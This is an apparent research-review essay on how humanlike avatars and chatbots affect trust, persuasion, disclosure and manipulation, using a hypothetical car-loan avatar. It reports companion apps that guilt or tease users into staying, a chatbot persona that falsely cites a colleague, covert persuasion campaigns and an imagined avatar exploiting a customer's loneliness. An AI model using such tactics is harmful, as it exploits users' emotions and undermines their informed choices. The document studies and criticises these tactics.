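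The first experiment recruited 1,100 people in ten countries. After about four minutes of chat, 68 percent rated the bot somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 percent rated it conscious. When asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, people mentioned how the conversation flowed (32 percent), whether the bot understood their perspective (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). They rarely mentioned consciousness. Avatar companies such as Nuance Labs are working on this kind of timing and flow.

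The second experiment tested cause and effect with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied appearance and delivery. Some people saw a robot emoji and got replies in a neutral, uniform style, while others saw a human emoji and a name such as Alex, and got informal replies that varied in speed. The researchers also varied sociability. Some versions were warm, showed empathy and asked personal follow-up questions, while others kept to the facts.

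People who got both sets of humanlike features rated the bot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than people who got neither. They also wrote more to it (*d* = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation). To measure trust, the researchers used a trust game, in which a player decides how many of 100 points to give a partner in the hope of a return. The most and least humanlike bots received almost identical amounts (*d* = 0.002). A further test ruled out a difference as large as a fifth of a standard deviation, which is evidence that any average effect on trust was small.

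The results differed by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the more humanlike bot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a humanlike appearance but no extra warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the team presents these comparisons as exploratory. They are a reason for a company to test an avatar in each country where it plans to use it, but they are too limited to support generalizations about Brazilians or Japanese people.

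The humanlike features didn't change people's views of the bot's competence or intelligence. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that humanlike design increases trust only when people also believe the system is capable and shares their goals. If so, a friendly face might increase trust in the lender's avatar more than in a bot that chats about food, because the avatar also produces accurate repayment figures instantly.

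The team concludes that humanlike design didn't cause over-trust in these mundane conversations. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because no participant had to decide whether to accept a wrong answer. Users can trust two agents equally on average but make very different mistakes with each. In the example above, users followed the text agent 72 times in 100, including 12 times when its answer was wrong. Users could also follow another agent 72 times, but on 27 wrong answers. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to financial or medical advice, or to systems with a voice or a body.

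### Adding a voice or a face

There is less research on voices and faces, and it doesn't show a consistent gain in trust either. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people with psychological training played distressed first-year students and talked to several versions of a support agent. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave the voice-only versions an average of 7.5 for trust and the versions with a face 7.05. With so few participants, that gap could easily be chance, and the team didn't test its significance. The voice-only agents also ran on ChatGPT's voice mode, while those with a face used a Soul Machines virtual human, so other differences between the products may have affected trust.

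Judging by the interviews, a face might not help because it gives users more to respond to, including more that can go wrong. One participant said a friendly face made it easier to talk, but another was distressed when the avatar showed negative expressions. A third liked the voice alone because it let them imagine someone trustworthy.

Many studies of avatars can't show whether people's trust is well calibrated. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (Boumans, Cramer and colleagues, 2025), 165 adults over 40 watched videos of a hospital avatar answering questions about hip surgery and delirium. Their average trust was 3.92 out of 6 when they imagined being the patient and 4.31 when they imagined being a relative. The study had no text version for comparison, and viewers didn't have to decide whether to act on an answer. They found the avatar fairly trustworthy,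 but they might have rated a persuasive avatar that gave bad advice just as highly.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured how an AI's voice affected people's decisions. They had 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses, listen to an AI recommendation and choose again. The humanlike voice breathed audibly and hesitated with an "ähm", while the other was flat and low. Listeners rated the humanlike voice warmer and more trustworthy, though no more competent, but the type of voice made no detectable difference to their choices. They changed their diagnosis 46 percent of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 1 percent of the time when it agreed.

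So a voice can lead people to say they trust it more without making them rely more on its advice, but the evidence for this is limited. The estimate of the voice's effect on changes of diagnosis was so imprecise that a large effect remains possible, and listeners found both voices fairly artificial. The researchers also didn't score the diagnoses for accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether people had followed good advice or bad.

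The AI's agreement had a strong effect whichever voice it used. People's confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed with them, and fell by less than a tenth of a point when it disagreed. An avatar that agrees with someone's mistaken belief may therefore make them more certain of it.

An older experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019), described in *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023), is more reassuring. It compared a computer, a virtual character and a human as advisers, each giving either good or mixed advice. People asked for more advice from the advisers who gave good advice, whatever they looked like. When people can see how good the advice is, its quality can matter more to them than the adviser's appearance.

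### When people follow wrong answers

The closest real match to the worked example is a study from rural India. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 community health workers in Rajasthan mock-ups of WhatsApp chats with four chatbots, which gave the same information but had different personas. One was a plain robot, one cited what most health workers in the area do, one spoke as a friend and told stories about a named colleague, and one spoke for the state health department. Each worker saw four exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice, about half of which was wrong.

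| Persona | Routine questions: right advice followed | Routine questions: wrong advice followed | Contested questions: right advice followed | Contested questions: wrong advice followed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robot | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| Group of peers | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| Friend | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health department | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

Routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, had clear answers. Contested questions were about conflicts between the guidelines and local life, such as a mother wanting to give birth in hospital when her family objects.

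The workers liked the friend best, preferring it in 53 of its 61 comparisons with other personas. They preferred the health department in only 11 of its 61. A company that chose a persona by asking users which they liked best would have picked the one whose wrong advice the workers followed most often.

These percentages are based on small counts: the health department's 9 percent, for example, is one wrong answer followed out of 11. Workers followed the friend's wrong advice significantly more often than the robot's, but the evidence that the friend made them worse at telling right advice from wrong did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.095).

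The friend persona sounded warm, but it also falsely told workers that a colleague had done what it recommended. That would be a sensible reason to follow the advice if it were true. One worker said of the colleague, "She knows what happens in our kind of village". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of the false claim.

The formal tone prompted one worker to slow down and compare the advice with what she already knew, which is how she spotted the mistake. But these workers had years of experience and training in the official guidelines. A customer who has never compared loans has much less to check an official-sounding avatar against and might obey it, so this doesn't show that advisers should sound official. Removing the human persona wasn't enough to calibrate trust, since the workers still followed more than half of the plain robot's wrong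 advice.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, isolated warmth more cleanly. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. A neutral chatbot generated the answers, and a warm one rewrote them with emojis and emotional language. The researchers made each warm version open with "Amazing question!" Participants could check the answers online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

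People who used the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. The difference in warmth was modest: participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. Access to the web didn't solve the problem. Some people checked everything and others checked nothing, depending more on what they already thought of chatbots than on the answer itself. A link prompting users to check an answer may therefore do little for the people who most need to check.

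### Learning how reliable an adviser is

People can adjust their trust if they find out when the adviser was wrong. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the true answers came to treat helpful and unhelpful assistants differently. In a second experiment without this feedback, by the final rounds the assistant's helpfulness made no difference to how much it swayed participants.

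The car-loan customer is in the second situation. She may not learn for years, if ever, that the longer loan was a mistake, because she won't see how the shorter one would have gone. She gets even less feedback about what the avatar infers from her voice. Content disclosure would let her catch a mistaken inference before she signs.

*How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* cites work by de Visser and colleagues (2016), who found that a mistake may damage trust less when the agent resembles a person. This would help users keep trusting a good adviser that makes an occasional mistake, but they would also need to see more mistakes from a poor adviser before they stopped listening to it.

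### How few studies measure calibration

Wadhwa and colleagues, Yazan and colleagues, and the quiz study on chatbot politeness all varied how humanlike or friendly a chatbot adviser seemed and counted right and wrong answers separately. Neither Wadhwa's nor Yazan's chatbot had a moving face or a voice. The experiments with a face or a voice measured stated trust, or reliance on advice that nobody had scored as right or wrong. Kulms and Kopp compared good advisers with mixed ones, which shows whether people can choose an adviser but not whether they can spot its individual mistakes.

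Trust ratings are still useful. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people repeatedly rated their trust in an AI assistant while working with it. Higher trust was associated with more reliance on wrong advice, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across the tasks, and low trust was associated with rejecting good advice. The researchers grouped interactions by trust level before calculating the correlations, which averages out individual differences and makes the link look stronger than it would be for any one user. A very high trust rating is a reason to check for overreliance, but it doesn't show how much there is.

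On this evidence, warm or peer-like text can make people accept more wrong answers, at least in some settings. Whether a talking face adds to the effect is unknown. A company could settle this with a simple experiment, giving the same advice, some of it deliberately wrong, through text, voice and an avatar, and counting how often people follow the wrong answers. To detect a rise in that rate from 40 to 55 percent with the usual statistical power, it would need about 170 judgements of wrong answers for each version, or more if each person judged several. A lender that already has an avatar could run this experiment, provided it used pretend loans and told participants afterwards which advice was wrong.

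### What people tell an avatar

Trust also affects what users reveal. The finding mentioned earlier with Ellie, that people open up more readily to a virtual human, comes from an experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2014). Participants told a virtual human more when they believed no person was watching. Everyone faced a virtual human, so the interviewer's appearance can't explain the difference.

A humanlike face may itself affect how much people say. In *Talking Surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2026), 80 people in Britain answered follow-up questions from either a photorealistic avatar or a text chatbot. The avatar group gave longer and more informative answers but were no more satisfied. Some disliked the delays between turns or found the avatar eerie. But the avatar group spoke their answers while the chatbot group typed, and people may say more when they talk.

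Krajcovic and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and Broadbent (2025) in which humanlike agents encouraged students to disclose things about themselves but discouraged them from sharing sensitive health information, such as about tobacco and sex. This fits with Lucas's result if a face makes people talk more but also makes them feel watched. An avatar that looks human but clearly says it is software might then get people to talk freely without making them fear judgement. Companies are now selling something close to that combination, but nobody seems to have tested it against the alternatives.

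The promise "You'll always know you're talking to an AI" may also lead a customer to believe that no person will ever learn what she says or how she sounds. Ellie's measurements went to a clinician, and a lender could pass its user model to a loan officer. To judge what is safe to say, the customer needs to know who will receive the AI's conclusions about her, as well as that she is talking to an AI.

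### What an avatar's expressions suggest about its senses

A person who frowns in sympathy has usually noticed something, but an avatar can make the same face without detecting anything. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, a program that adds an animated character to an existing voice assistant. Deskmate generates the character's mouth movements and expressions from the loudness and rhythm of the assistant's own speech. The character can look engaged in the conversation even though the software that animates its face has no access to the microphone.

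Text chatbots create similar impressions by simpler means. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, examined ten conversations on each of six platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. They note that most chatbots reveal their replies bit by bit, which looks like thinking, and offer lines such as "That must have been hard". They argue that these features lead people to believe the system understands how they feel when it has only processed what they typed, but their audit didn't test what users believed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) offers some experimental support, since describing language models as companions changed the mental capacities people attributed to them. The effects on how much people relied on the models were less clear.

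Users can also underestimate what an avatar perceives. Only a minority of the people who met the automatic Ellie agreed that she could sense their nonverbal behaviour, although the system was tracking it. An expressive avatar may seem to perceive more than it does, and a reserved one less. The lender could exploit either impression, by making the avatar look understanding when it has measured nothing, or by keeping its face neutral while it estimates the customer's finances.

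Deskmate could help researchers find out how strong these impressions are. Hamada and Gu designed it for randomised experiments that compare the same voice assistant with no character, a still character or a character whose mouth moves. They haven't yet tested how the character affects users. A useful experiment would ask people in each group what they think the system can see and hear, and compare their answers with what its sensors record.

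## When responding to an inferred emotion becomes manipulation

A car salesperson who sees a customer hesitate will usually change the pitch, and most people accept this as part of the job. The lender's avatar does something similar when it infers that a customer is hesitant, warms its voice and offers her a longer loan. Whether this is manipulation, rather than rapport or persuasion, depends on how the avatar's response affects her decision.

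Rapport is the ease and mutual attention that people feel when a conversation goes well. An avatar can try to build it by nodding at the right moments, without pushing the user towards any choice. Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does. When the avatar points out that the longer loan costs $112 less a month, it is trying to persuade the customer, and she can check the claim. Manipulation is influence that most people think wrongs its target, but philosophers disagree about why.

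### Hidden influence and careless influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, such as a fear or a cognitive bias. The influence is hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Persuasion instead offers people reasons they can examine, while coercion leaves them aware that they have no acceptable alternative.

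Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. For example, people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. On Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reason for it.

The two accounts differ on whether a company can end manipulation by telling the user what it is doing. It can if manipulation has to be hidden, but if manipulation is careless influence, the company could tell her everything and still manipulate her.

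Suppose a customer pauses for a long time over the figures, and the avatar infers that she is confused. It slows down and explains how much interest she would pay on each loan. She doesn't know why it slowed down, but this is not manipulation on either account, because the avatar doesn't exploit a weakness and it helps her see the reasons for and against each loan.

Klenk's verdict could change if the lender kept this feature only because slow explanations sell more loans. The lender would then not care whether the customer understood, even though her conversation would be the same. It seems odd to call a clear explanation manipulative because of the motive behind it. But the motive matters to the next customer, because an avatar tuned only to sell will stop explaining when explanations no longer help it sell loans.

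Suppose another customer gives long answers and seems reluctant to end the call. The avatar infers that she is lonely. It tells her that it has loved talking to her and would hate her to leave before she finishes the application. This is manipulation on both accounts, because the avatar is covertly exploiting her loneliness and its professed affection is not a good reason to take out a seven-year loan.

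The accounts disagree if the avatar first makes a full content and use disclosure, such as "The system has concluded that you are lonely. I am going to be more affectionate, because lonely customers sign more often." If the avatar then presses her in the same way, its influence is no longer hidden. On the first account, it may be exploiting her but is not manipulating her, while Klenk would still call it manipulation.

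Defenders of the first account could reply that a single announcement doesn't keep the customer aware of an influence. Ten minutes later, she may respond to the avatar's warmth without remembering what it told her. This reply is reasonable, but it means that a disclosure would have to be effective when she decides, and a sentence at the start of the call might not be enough.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

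The best-known warning about manipulative avatars is Louis Rosenberg's *The Manipulation Problem* (2023). Rosenberg, of the company Unanimous AI, compares a persuasive agent to a thermostat, which measures a house's temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the heating. In a conversation, the target is whatever the agent's sponsor wants the user to do. The agent tries to influence the user, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again.

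| Step | In the loan conversation | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The avatar recommends the seven-year loan. | Demonstrated, most convincingly in text |
| Detect the reaction | The microphone picks up a pause and a flat voice. | Demonstrated for signals, but often unreliable for feelings |
| Adjust | The avatar changes its tone or its argument. | Demonstrated technically, but without good evidence that adapting to emotion makes an agent more persuasive |
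| Repeat | The avatar keeps whatever brings her closer to signing. | Still a forecast for loops that run on emotion |

Rosenberg's paper offers an argument and a forecast but reports no experiment. Rosenberg predicts that agents will use webcams to read fleeting expressions, facial blood flow and pupil size, and that they will be far more perceptive than human salespeople. They would also learn over time whether a particular person gives in more easily to facts, to emotional appeals or to appeals to insecurity. A later chapter, *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), illustrates the idea with *Privacy Lost*, a fictional short film in which members of a family each see a different virtual waiter, who reads their expressions and sells them more food. Rosenberg adds that selling people extras does not in itself threaten society, and worries more about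 propaganda.

A simple version of the loop already works in text, where a chatbot makes an argument, reads the user's objection and answers it. Software can also adjust to an inferred emotion in real time. *PAIR* (2026) describes a prototype that picks a target emotion and then coordinates the pace and pitch of its voice, the colour of the screen and a pulse in its avatar. The pulse slows when the aim is to calm the user. Nineteen adults completed a 14-day trial. The prototype was designed for emotional support, so it shows that software can detect and adjust, but provides no evidence about selling.

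An avatar could run Rosenberg's loop well even if emotion recognition is as poor as the tests of unscripted monologues suggest, because the loop needs only a signal that predicts what customers will do. The lender's system could learn that customers who glance at the price are more likely to sign if the avatar mentions the monthly payment next. It might never produce a label such as "hesitant". The lender would then have no conclusion to disclose, but it could still tell the customer that her glance had changed what the avatar said.

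### What a face and a voice add

Avatars don't reliably create rapport. In *TANDE* (2026), young adults had emotional conversations with versions of an avatar that gave different listening signals. The signals made no significant difference to rapport, engagement or how empathetic the avatar seemed. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), users of a companion chatbot felt more rapport if they had helped create its avatar than if they got a ready-made one. Neither group differed significantly from users whose chatbot had no avatar.

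An avatar can still change what people choose. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 576 people in the United States. Participants talked about sustainable shopping with one of four avatars or a text chatbot, or had no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actress Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Each was a still picture with a live synthetic voice.

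Before and after the conversation, everyone chose one product from each pair of equally priced snacks, shampoos, soaps and fruit, but didn't buy any of them. One product in each pair had less packaging. Even people who had talked to no one picked an average of 0.57 more low-packaging products out of four the second time, perhaps because they had worked out what the test was about.

After adjusting for starting scores and personal characteristics, the researchers found that people who talked to an avatar chose between 0.40 and 0.61 more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot had no detectable effect. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman, since both had an ordinary persona and the same facts about packaging. People who talked to the woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products than those who had no conversation.

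This is good evidence that speaking with an avatar can influence a choice more than typing to a chatbot. It doesn't show whether the picture, the synthetic voice or speaking aloud made the difference, because all three changed together. The effect was also narrow. No avatar made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information, and only the whale significantly improved their general attitudes to the environment.

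The avatar could influence people without seeming more credible to them. The unnamed woman and the text chatbot received the same average credibility rating, 4.69 out of 7. A lender that surveyed its customers about trust could therefore miss its avatar's influence.

About two months later, 287 participants returned and made the choices again. Only those who had talked to the whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation, by 0.66. The estimate for the unnamed woman was 0.26, but its margin of error included both no effect and an effect larger than the original one. The whale didn't significantly outperform the other avatars in direct comparisons. Some participants had talked to their assigned agent again in between, so the result doesn't show that the effect of a single conversation lasted two months.

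None of this makes the avatars manipulative. They argued openly for less packaging and gave people relevant facts. But the chatbot had the same facts, so the avatars' extra influence came from their delivery. People may have listened more carefully to a voice, in which case the avatar helped them consider the reasons, or they may have wanted to please the avatar. Either way, a lender that uses an avatar to recommend a longer loan benefits from this extra influence, even without emotion recognition.

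### How persuasive AI is in conversation

The strongest evidence that AI can change minds comes from text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models and human persuaders talked to nearly 7,000 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues by vote and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with a debater moved people's opinions on British policies by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

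The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. An avatar may lose part of this advantage, since speaking 294 words takes about two minutes. It could recover some by showing tables and arguments on the screen while it talks.

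*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven older studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders (*g* = 0.02, a fiftieth of a standard deviation). Results varied widely between studies. Its literature search ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages, several of them by versions of GPT-3. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models in live conversation, so their results are a better guide to how persuasive a current avatar's words could be.

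A chatbot can change someone's view of a subject only if the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved opinions in another group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

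The hidden campaign had few chances to work. Four in ten of the people it targeted never saw basic income mentioned, and when the chatbot did bring it up, it typically wrote about 54 words on it. Even so, people in this group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

These results are reassuring about secret political persuasion by everyday assistants, but much less so about the lender. Its customer has come to talk about a loan, so the avatar can make its case throughout the conversation. She is more like the people who had the openly persuasive chat, who saw clearly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and changed their minds anyway. Telling her that she is talking to a sales avatar would be honest, but it probably wouldn't stop it from persuading her.

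### Knowing the user in advance

Personalisation means using what a company knows about someone to choose what to tell them. It doesn't require a camera or reading the person's emotions during the conversation. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people decided how to allocate resources in scenarios about fitness, nutrition and investment, then discussed each decision with an agent based on GPT-4. In some versions, the agent had information about the participant, including demographics, transcripts of earlier conversations and how readily the person tended to conform.

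People moved further towards the agent's recommendation when it had this information, and also when it had detailed facts about the options. The researchers call the experiment preliminary because it was small and used only one model. The wider evidence is mixed. Vonschallen and colleagues cite studies in which messages tailored to someone's personality or politics were more persuasive, while Velez and colleagues describe the known effects of political microtargeting as modest. Only one of the 12 estimates that Hölbling and colleagues combined involved personalisation.

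The experiment also mixed two kinds of knowledge that matter differently for manipulation. If the lender knows that a customer drives 40 miles to work, the avatar can give her a relevant reason by telling her which car would be cheaper to run. If the lender knows that she tends to conform, the avatar can use that tendency by telling her that most people choose a seven-year loan. Participants' extra compliance could have come from either kind of knowledge. Customers also can't tell which kind a company is using if it says only that it "personalises" its advice.

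### Reading emotions during the conversation

To isolate the effect of emotion reading, researchers would have to give two groups the same agent, arguments and offers, and let the agent respond to emotion in only one group. None of the experiments on persuasion and personalisation described so far did this. Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues came closer in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment* (2025). They note that there are still no thorough experiments on whether emotional alignment works for robots as it does between people.

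In their experiment, NAO, a small humanoid robot, interviewed 42 university students about their study habits and tried to convince them that sleep and moderate amounts of caffeine help academic performance. For 27 students, software transcribed what they said, estimated the emotion in their words and selected a prewritten reply to match. The other 15 heard neutral replies. Students who heard the matched replies thought the robot was more empathetic and attributed more of a mind to it, but they were no more persuaded.

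This is only weak evidence that adapting to emotion doesn't persuade. With groups of 27 and 15, the experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. In the study of basic income, a whole persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations. Most students probably already believed that sleep was good for them, which left little room for persuasion. The robot also used only their words, so we can learn little from the result about an avatar that reads faces and voices.

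A different experiment suggests that an agent can use a person's movements to influence them without inferring any emotion. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite Bailenson and Yee (2005), in which a virtual agent that copied people's head movements after a short delay was more persuasive than one that moved independently. The copying influenced people without their noticing and without giving them a reason to agree. But the software drew no conclusions about them, so a law or policy that required companies to disclose only their inferences wouldn't cover this kind of imitation.

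The lender could measure the effect of emotion reading much more precisely than a university laboratory could. It could turn on the feature for a random half of its customers and count how many in each half took the longer loan. To detect a rise from 30 to 33 percent, it would need about 3,800 customers in each half, which a busy website could reach quickly. The lender might then know that reading customers' voices led more of them to take the longer loan, while customers and outside researchers could not find out. Use disclosure would have to include that result to tell customers what the feature was for.

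### Companion apps that don't want users to leave

The clearest evidence of emotional manipulation by conversational AI comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance by text. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes a test in which a language model chatted briefly with six popular apps and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so companion chatbots can evidently operate without them.

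The team then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye message. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, with the neutral one worded differently, and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

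| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Inclination to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claim that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

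Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but not because they enjoyed the conversation more. The hint worked largely by making people curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, as some stayed to object. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if they could hurt the software's feelings.

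The word "goodbye" was enough to trigger these tactics, so none of them required emotion recognition. They did not require a long relationship either, since in a further experiment the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

The results count against the view that manipulation must be hidden. An app that begs someone not to leave is acting openly, yet people stayed longer, and those who read the exchange rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could answer that two facts were still hidden, that the app has no needs and that the company gains when people stay. That explains some cases, but a user who knew both facts could still feel rude about leaving, and an app that exploited her politeness would be treating her much as a guilt-tripping relative does. Klenk's account handles this case better. It also better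 explains why announcing a plan to exploit a customer's loneliness wouldn't excuse the lender.

Noticing manipulation helps people resist it, at least in part. A newer summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that people who perceived a manipulative intent were less likely to stay because they were curious. This weakens the most effective tactic, which relied on curiosity. But people who notice the manipulation may still get angry and stay to argue.

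Companies also have a reason to prefer the tactics that users mind least. The needy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint kept them about six times as long as a neutral farewell, without changing how inclined they were to quit. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would drop the needy and coercive replies and keep the hint. When a customer says she wants to think it over, the lender's avatar could likewise tell her there is one more rate it hasn't shown her. If she stayed and signed, the lender would record a sale and no complaint.

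## Whether a system can show what it has inferred

The lender can't tell its customer what the avatar concluded about her unless the lender can find that out. That depends mostly on how engineers built the avatar.

### What each design leaves behind

Content disclosure is easiest when a separate classifier passes the language model a label, such as "hesitant, 0.71", where 0.71 is the classifier's score for that label. The lender can then show the label on the customer's screen with very little engineering.

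The saved label doesn't show whether it changed her offer. To find out, the lender could rerun the conversation with the label deleted. A language model's replies vary by chance, so the lender would need many runs with the label and many without it. Suppose the avatar offers the seven-year loan in 80 of 100 runs with the label and in 30 of 100 without it. At least 50 of those 80 offers depended on the label. The lender could then make a use disclosure by truthfully telling her that the guess probably changed her offer.

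A perception model writes a description instead of choosing a label. It might send the language model the sentence "She looks at the price, pauses and answers flatly, and seems worried about affording it." The lender can save and show this sentence too, and it gives the customer more to dispute because it includes the signals behind the guess. But the language model may then infer that she is short of money, and the description would not include that inference.

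Text that passes between two programs isn't always readable either. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) examines a system that represents speech to a language model by selecting tokens, the word pieces that such models use to build text. A simple program that counted the selected tokens identified the speaker's emotion in 63 percent of recordings, compared with 24 percent for always guessing the most common emotion. But almost none of the selected tokens were words naming an emotion, and the most frequent were unrelated word pieces. A company could save every token from such a system and still have nothing that a customer would recognise as a statement about her mood.

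An end-to-end model takes in sound and images and produces speech. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and any conclusion about the customer exists only in those numbers. Whoever runs the model can save the activations, but a lender that rents a closed model usually receives only the reply, so it would depend on the vendor to extract the conclusion.

| Design | What a company can log | What it could show the customer | What the log leaves out |
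|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A label, a score and a time | "Hesitant" | Whether the label affected the reply |
| Perception model | A written description | "Seems worried about affording it" | Anything the language model infers from the description |
| End-to-end model | The recording, the reply and the activations | Nothing readable without a further tool | The conclusion in words |

### TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard

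*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a text chatbot with a panel that shows what the model appears to have inferred about the user. Others had proposed such displays without testing how people would react to one. The researchers, mainly at Harvard, built TalkTuner with Llama-2-Chat 13B, an openly available model from Meta, because they needed access to the model's activations.

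They read the activations with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(⟨*x*, *θ*⟩), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the list of 5,120 activations that one layer of the model computes for one token, *θ* is a list of 5,120 weights, and ⟨*x*, *θ*⟩ is the weighted sum. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training leaves the language model unchanged and sets these weights so that the probability is high for, say, conversations with older adults and low for all others.

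Probes are trained on examples with known answers, but the team could not find a suitable collection of real conversations labelled with users' characteristics. They therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write about 13,900 conversations, with instructions such as making the user male and having the conversation reflect that. They added the beginning of a chatbot message, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", to each conversation and read the activations at its last word. They trained a separate set of probes for every layer and tested them on the fifth of the conversations they had held back.

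High accuracy on this test shows that the activations contain information about the user, but the model might never draw on it. To test for an effect on the answers, the team trained a second set of probes, called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's own message. The weights of a control probe point in a direction among the activations, for example towards "high socioeconomic status". The team pushed the activations along that direction while the model wrote its answer:

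*x*′ = *x* + *Nv*

The vector *v* is the direction of the push and *N* is its strength. They set *N* to 8 and applied the push in ten of the model's layers. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once pushed each way, and GPT-4 had to tell which answer came from which push. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

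| Attribute | Categories | Best probe accuracy on invented conversations | Answer pairs GPT-4 matched correctly |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 97% |

Some of the changes affected the content of the answers as well as their tone. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the team pushed its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

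The finished dashboard combines both kinds of probe. Each attribute starts as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the dashboard shows the most likely category with a confidence from 0 to 100 percent and flags any changes. A user who disagrees can pin an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100 percent, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

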